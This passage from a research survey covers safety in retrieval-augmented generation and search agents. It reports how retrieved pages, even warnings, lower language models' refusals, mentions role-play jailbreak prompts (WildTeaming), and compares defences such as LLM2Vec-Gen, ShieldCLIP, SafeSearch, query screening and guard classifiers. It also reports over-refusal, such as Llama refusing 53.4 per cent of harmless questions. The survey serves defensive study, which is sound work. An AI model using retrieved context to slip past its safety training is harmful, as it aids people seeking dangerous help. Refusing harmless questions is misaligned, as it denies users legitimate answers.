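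Random documents led to the lowest harm rates, partly because the models could not find an answer in them. Their prompt limited them to the documents, and many replied that the information was missing. When Phi-4 had no documents, it refused one violent request as inappropriate and unsafe. When it had articles about gardening, it replied that the documents did not cover the subject. A classifier would count both replies as safe, but the second does not suggest that Phi-4 would refuse if the next search found relevant documents.

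Better retrievers tend to find more harmful material, but the language models did not follow this pattern. When given the answer, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that the more capable models may also have better safeguards, though five models are too few to establish this.

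### Agents that fetch pages and run searches

Some systems let the language model itself call a search or page-fetching tool, which makes it an agent. Nawal and colleagues tested such agents with their collection of web pages. In the main test, the agent fetched a given page and then answered a harmful request on the basis of it. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages over eight open models:

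- Without a page, the score was 1.80.
- With a page on an unrelated subject, it was 1.72.
- With a relevant page that opposed the behaviour, it was 2.25.
- With a relevant page that directly enabled it, it was 2.91.

Even warnings can make a harmful answer more likely. The score rose with opposing pages for seven of the eight models, although the increase was statistically reliable for only five. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused a request about bomb threats but fully complied when given a page on how fire wardens should respond to emergencies. The researchers think a relevant page activates what the model learned about the subject in training. As evidence, they found that the harmful details were often absent from the page, and that hiding words specific to the subject restored refusals.

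The timing of the fetch also affected the score. The average over all kinds of relevant page was 2.66 when the agent fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it had already fetched the page in response to a harmless one. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

Commercial models showed the same tendency, though often weakly. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, and those models still refused most such requests. The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 0.61.

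In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let agents built on four small open models and GPT-4o-mini search for themselves, and measured how often they refused harmful requests. On one of the two sets of requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 per cent without retrieval, 68 per cent with access to Wikipedia and 55 per cent with one of two web-search agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 96 to 85 per cent with Wikipedia. A drop in refusals does not always mean a similar rise in harm. Llama-3.2-3B's refusals on the same set fell from 98 to 86 per cent with Wikipedia, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5.

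In a further test with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the loss of safety. More documents and repeated searches added little, and more accurate searches did not make the model less safe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They suggest that instructions to search and summarise may lead the model to treat the request as a task to complete rather than something to assess for safety.

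### Harmful text or mere context

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence from the experiment. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the quality of the search, but they did not deliberately include irrelevant documents. Nawal and colleagues did, as did Indira Saravanan and Fraser, and in both studies the harm was on average no greater than without documents, so extra text alone was not enough to make these models less safe. However, RAG-Safety-Bench used fairly short documents, with at most three per question and about 12,000 characters each, so the result may not hold for much longer inputs.

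The studies also agree that documents containing the answer, or directly enabling the behaviour, do the most harm. Their results differ for documents that are on the subject but do not help with the request. An and colleagues found that such documents made most models less safe, as did Nawal and colleagues, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect only for Qwen.

Differences in the prompts might explain this. RAG-Safety-Bench used an instruction to answer only from the documents, which discourages models from adding what they learned in training, whereas Nawal and colleagues asked for an answer based on the page. But An and colleagues tried both kinds of instruction and found nearly the same rates of unsafe answers.

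The choice of models explains more of the difference. Four of the eight open models in Nawal and colleagues' test belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Opposing pages raised the scores of these four by about 0.70 on average, and the scores of the other four by about 0.20. Three models appear in both this study and RAG-Safety-Bench, with similar results. Qwen2.5-7B became clearly less safe in both studies. Gemma-3-12B did not in either, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable increase in either.

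An and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of RAG-Safety-Bench. Safe documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3 to 7.9 per cent, while related documents did not make the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B less safe. The studies used different questions and model versions, and they also defined "safe" differently. An and colleagues counted a document as safe unless two language models both judged it harmful. RAG-Safety-Bench was stricter and required that its related documents could not answer even part of the question. If some of An and colleagues' safe documents contained part of an answer, the two results would be compatible. Researchers could check this by applying the stricter test to those documents, which neither study did.

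The dispute matters less for someone searching a collection like AdvBench-IR, where most of the retrieved passages are harmful and the higher rates for harmful documents therefore apply. The effect of safe documents matters more to an operator who has removed harmful material from a collection and assumes the system is now safe.

### Models that these studies did not test

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They left out commercial models because the test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. An and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for RAG, such as Cohere's Command R. Such training might make a model rely more closely on the retrieved documents. That could reduce the harmful material it adds from memory, but could also make it more likely to repeat a harmful passage.

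The newest commercial models with a stated version in these studies, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to harmful passages. Tests without retrieval only partly predict how safe a model will be with it. An and colleagues found that the safety ranking of models stayed mostly the same when they added documents. But in RAG-Safety-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with either the answer or related documents.

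## Safeguards for retrievers and the systems built on them

BehnamGhader and colleagues call for safer retrievers in their 2025 paper but do not test any defence. They also ask for research on how well retrievers can find personal information and on how to limit that ability.

Their 2026 paper on LLM2Vec-Gen responds to the call for safer retrievers, though it is mainly about better embeddings in general. Harmful retrieval is one of three things it tests, and none of the tests concerns personal information.

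### A retriever that embeds the answer

LLM2Vec-Gen embeds the reply a language model would probably give to a query, whereas an ordinary retriever embeds the query itself. If someone asks where polar bears live, the reply would be about the Arctic. A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, and a refusal has less in common with harmful instructions than the request does, so harmful passages should rank lower.

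An earlier method, HyDE, has a language model write several hypothetical answers to each query and embeds those, which slows down every search. LLM2Vec-Gen predicts the embedding of the reply without writing the reply. BehnamGhader and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The language model writes its own reply to each of 160,000 user questions, so nobody has to supply correct answers or matching passages.
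2. A second model, the teacher, turns each reply into an embedding. The teacher is the unsupervised LLM2Vec version of the same language model.
3. The researchers add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary and place them after each question. The model processes the question and the tokens together, which gives each token a representation that depends on the question.
4. Two small networks convert the ten representations, and the average of the results is the query's embedding.

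Training changes only the new tokens and the small networks, about 13 million parameters for a 4B model. The language model stays frozen, so the same copy can still write text.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The alignment loss for question i is

L_align = ‖eᵢ − êᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the teacher's embedding of the written reply and êᵢ is the embedding calculated from the ten tokens. The loss is zero if the two are identical. The reconstruction loss is

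L_recon = −Σⱼ log P(rᵢ,ⱼ | pᵢ¹, …, pᵢ¹⁰, rᵢ,₁, …, rᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Here rᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th token of the reply, and pᵢ¹ to pᵢ¹⁰ are vectors that a small network makes from the ten tokens' representations. P is the probability the frozen model assigns to the correct next token when it receives those vectors instead of the question. The loss is low if the vectors contain enough information to reconstruct the reply.

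On a sample of ten embedding tasks, the 4B model scored 67.9 when trained with both losses, 67.5 with alignment alone and 43.1 with reconstruction alone. Reconstruction mainly makes the embeddings readable. The model could turn an embedding back into a fitting reply in more than 80 per cent of cases when trained with reconstruction, but almost never without it.

BehnamGhader and colleagues chose the teacher based on their explanation of why retrievers lose the effects of safety training. Supervised contrastive learning rearranges the embedding space by relevance, so two texts with different content can end up close together because both suit similar queries. The unsupervised SimCSE step only pushes random texts apart. The researchers argue that this preserves most of the language model's own arrangement, so the teacher's embedding represents the reply faithfully.

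Their results do not test this explanation directly. The teacher has had only the lighter, unsupervised training, but at 4B and 8B it finds the harmful passages for more than half of the requests, so preserving the model's own arrangement is evidently not enough. The improvement seems to come from embedding the reply instead of the request.

### How much safer LLM2Vec-Gen is

These are the top-5 accuracies on AdvBench-IR for four sizes of Qwen-3, where lower is safer:

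| Model size | Unsupervised LLM2Vec | LLM2Vec-Gen | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 31.5 | 25.2 | 20.1% |
| 1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 22.6% |
| 4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 16.3% |
| 8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 17.0% |

At 8B, LLM2Vec-Gen still finds a correct harmful passage for 234 of the 520 requests, down from 282. The largest reduction is 22.6 per cent, though the abstract of the paper's first version gave 43.2 per cent. Ordinary retrieval at 8B improved slightly, from 42.7 to 43.3, so the drop in harmful retrieval is not just a result of worse search. At 4B, ordinary retrieval fell from 41.1 to 39.8.

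BehnamGhader and colleagues also checked whether LLM2Vec-Gen gives every harmful request the same refusal. They decoded the embeddings of 100 requests into refusals, then used a separate embedding model to measure how similar the refusals were to each other and how similar the requests were to each other. The average cosine similarity was 0.377 between refusals and 0.519 between requests, so the refusals were more varied. For LLM2Vec-Gen's own embeddings of all 520 requests, the average was 0.668, compared with 0.613 when the researchers told the model to repeat the query, so the embeddings had not collapsed into one point.

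The researchers attribute this to each refusal naming the subject it rejects. They present naming the subject as an advantage, but it may also limit the gain in safety, because a text that names a subject remains similar to passages about it. For a request about committing fraud, the words closest to the ten tokens' representations included "fraud" as well as "illegal" and "laws".

The retriever's safety also depends on which model writes the training replies, because the method can only pass on refusals that those replies contain. When the researchers trained the 4B model on replies from the 0.6B model, it generally retrieved more harmful passages than plain LLM2Vec.

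An operator who switched from supervised LLM2Vec to LLM2Vec-Gen at 8B would lose nearly 12 points on ordinary retrieval, where supervised LLM2Vec scores 55.2. With supervised training added, the best 8B version of LLM2Vec-Gen reached 52.8, but the researchers compared these versions only on ordinary tasks. At 8B, Liu and colleagues' ULME does better than LLM2Vec-Gen on both AdvBench-IR and ordinary retrieval.

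### Redirecting unsafe queries in image search

Researchers have reported much larger reductions for image search. CLIP, a widely used model, embeds images and captions in a shared space, so people can use text to search for images or an image to search for captions. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP to move unsafe embeddings towards safe ones.

Their training data contain 195,000 sets of four items: a real image, its caption, and a machine-made version of each that was meant to be harmful. In 47.7 per cent of the machine-made pairs, at least one item was safe. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. The researchers therefore labelled images and captions separately. Training pulls each unsafe item's embedding towards that of its real, safe counterpart and keeps safe items close to where a frozen copy of CLIP places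 them.

The researchers then used harmful captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. The first result was harmful for 95.2 per cent of the queries with CLIP and 3.5 per cent with ShieldCLIP. When they used harmful images to search captions, the rates were 95.4 per cent with CLIP and 20.8 per cent with ShieldCLIP.

This test suits the method because the mixture contains a safe counterpart for each harmful item, and the model was trained to move towards such counterparts. Few text collections have a safe counterpart for every harmful passage. The figures are also not comparable with those for AdvBench-IR, which count only passages written for the particular request.

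The drawback of stronger protection is clearer in ShieldCLIP than in LLM2Vec-Gen. When Poppi and colleagues gave more weight to keeping safe embeddings in place, 18.9 per cent of text queries returned a harmful image first. Giving more weight to redirection cut the rate to 1.5 per cent, but made the pictures from an image generator using the model less realistic. They chose a setting in between.

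### Curating the collection

An operator can also remove harmful passages before anyone searches. This works whether users read the results directly or receive an answer from a generator, and the operator does not have to guess their intentions. It may be the most practical safeguard for personal information, because an old friend and a stalker can enter the same search for someone's address.

Finding everything that needs removing is difficult. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose Wikipedia to represent a collection that its operator believes to be harmless but has not checked closely. Besides the questions on explosives, its articles supplied answers to 135 harmful questions about cyber-attacks, 76 about chemical weapons and 75 about suicide. Deleting all those articles would also remove material that students, doctors and security staff need.

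Their results give a rough idea of what perfect curation could achieve. When Qwen-2.5-7B received related articles instead of the one with the answer, it answered harmful questions accurately about as often as it did without any documents. Curation cannot remove what the generator learned in training, and some models give more unsafe answers even with safe documents.

### Screening queries and filtering passages

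A safety classifier can block a harmful query before the search or remove harmful passages from the results. Screening queries works best when the wording reveals the aim, as in most AdvBench requests, but it misses harmlessly worded queries that serve a harmful purpose. Filtering passages does not depend on how the query is worded, but it leaves safe passages that can still lead to unsafe answers. If the user reads the results directly, there is no further check after this filter.

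*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested both on agents that write their own search queries. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with other agents. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the same three sets of harmful requests. The last row is for SafeSearch, a training method that Zhan and colleagues developed.

| System | Qwen-2.5-7B, 2025 test | Qwen-2.5-7B, 2026 test | Llama-3.1-8B, 2026 test |
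|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 37.4 | 45.9 | 19.1 |
| Search agent | 52.0 | 52.1 | 27.3 |
| Agent with query screening | 48.8 | 43.5 | 20.5 |
| Agent with passage filtering | 50.9 | 45.4 | 22.2 |
| Agent trained with SafeSearch | 1.4 | 20.0 | 24.8 |

Zhan and colleagues call both filters ineffective on their own. In their test, query screening removed only 3.2 points of the 14.6-point gap between the search agent and the model without search. Screening did better in the later test, where it removed 6.8 of the 8.2 points that search had added for Llama, and slightly more than search had added for Qwen.

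Many harmful answers remain because the language models give them even without searching. This is especially true for WildTeaming, one of the three sets, whose prompts use role-play and similar techniques to get past safety training. Blocking a search is unlikely to make an agent much safer than the same model without search. Screening queries worked better than filtering passages in all three columns, but only by about two points.

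### Training the generator

SafeSearch changes the agent itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they earn. The training mixes about 79,000 ordinary questions, which earn a reward for correct answers, with about 12,000 harmful requests. For a harmful request, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

R = 0.5 × [s + 0.01 × Σₜ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ vₜ]

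The value s is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe. Otherwise it is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, so an answer that offers safe alternatives earns more than a bare refusal. The value vₜ is 1 if the agent's t-th query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 earns 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.505 after one safe query and 0.5 × (3 − 0.035) ≈ 1.483 after one unsafe query.

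The reward for queries is tiny, but it helped reduce harmful answers. On the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, another of the three sets, the 7B agent gave harmful answers to 32.4 per cent of requests when trained only on ordinary questions, 8.9 per cent when trained with SafeSearch but no query reward, and 2.2 per cent with the full method. It also ran searches for fewer of the harmful requests, 21.8 per cent, down from 72.8. Its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions stayed at 54.9 per cent. The 3B agent improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9 per cent of the WildTeaming requests.

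The 2026 test found much smaller gains. For Llama, SafeSearch lowered the average rate of harmful answers only from 27.3 to 24.8 per cent. The rate fell on WildTeaming, which also supplied SafeSearch's harmful training requests, but rose from 10.2 to 19.8 per cent on StrongREJECT, the third set. The choice of judge may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Zhan and colleagues used the same language model to give rewards in training and to score the finished agent, so the agent may have learned to suit that judge. Shen and colleagues used a different judge, and they were also promoting a competing method, COMPASS, which trains the agent on the individual steps where a search turns risky. With COMPASS, the average rate was 18.0 per cent for Qwen and 14.6 per cent for Llama.

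Zhan and colleagues searched only Wikipedia and acknowledge that harmful material is more common on the open web. Neither study used a collection like AdvBench-IR, where most results for a harmful request are harmful.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

Safety training can also make a model refuse too often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measures this with a test set called RAGRefuse. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, in fifteen combinations of harmless and harmful text. A question about how to assess chest pain might come with two useful passages and one about a forged medical certificate.

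Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose, and most often when the subject was chemistry. Filtering out harmful passages could therefore also help honest users, a benefit that rates of harmful answers do not measure. In the 2025 experiment by BehnamGhader and colleagues, however, harmful passages made a closely related Llama model refuse less often, perhaps because the prompt told it not to refuse.

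Maskey and colleagues reduced the refusals without retraining. They averaged the model's internal representations over harmless questions that it answered, did the same for harmless questions that it refused, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector v that points from refusing towards answering. While the model writes, they add it to the representation h at one layer:

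h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the vector's strength. The refusal rate fell to 4.3 per cent for Llama and to zero for Qwen. These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the researchers chose the layer and the strength using part of the test set. They also say that the model still refuses harmful requests, but their main results cover only harmless ones. A vector that makes refusals less likely could weaken justified refusals too, so an operator would need to measure refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

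### Checking the answers

Checking the finished answer can catch harmful text from any source, including what the generator learned in training, but it doesn't stop a user from reading harmful retrieved passages directly.

Such a check can be no more accurate than its classifier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how far three classifiers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard reached 0.66, while ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. The classifiers also miss different kinds of harmful content. Llama Guard flagged 24.0 per cent of responses to questions about cyber-attacks and 8.2 per cent of those to questions about assault, while ShieldGemma flagged 4.2 and 26.0 per cent respectively.

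Retrieved passages can also change the classifier's output. According to *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), adding a single retrieved document to a classifier's input changes many of its verdicts, and for most of the classifiers tested, adding more documents changes few others. This is a reason to screen the user's query before the system adds passages to it.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser advise operators to choose a classifier that suits the application, use several where possible, and keep people involved. They used their three classifiers to measure harm, not to block answers, so their results do not show how much harm blocking would prevent in a working system. Operators who use several classifiers must decide how many have to flag an answer before the system withholds it. If one is enough, the system will withhold more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.
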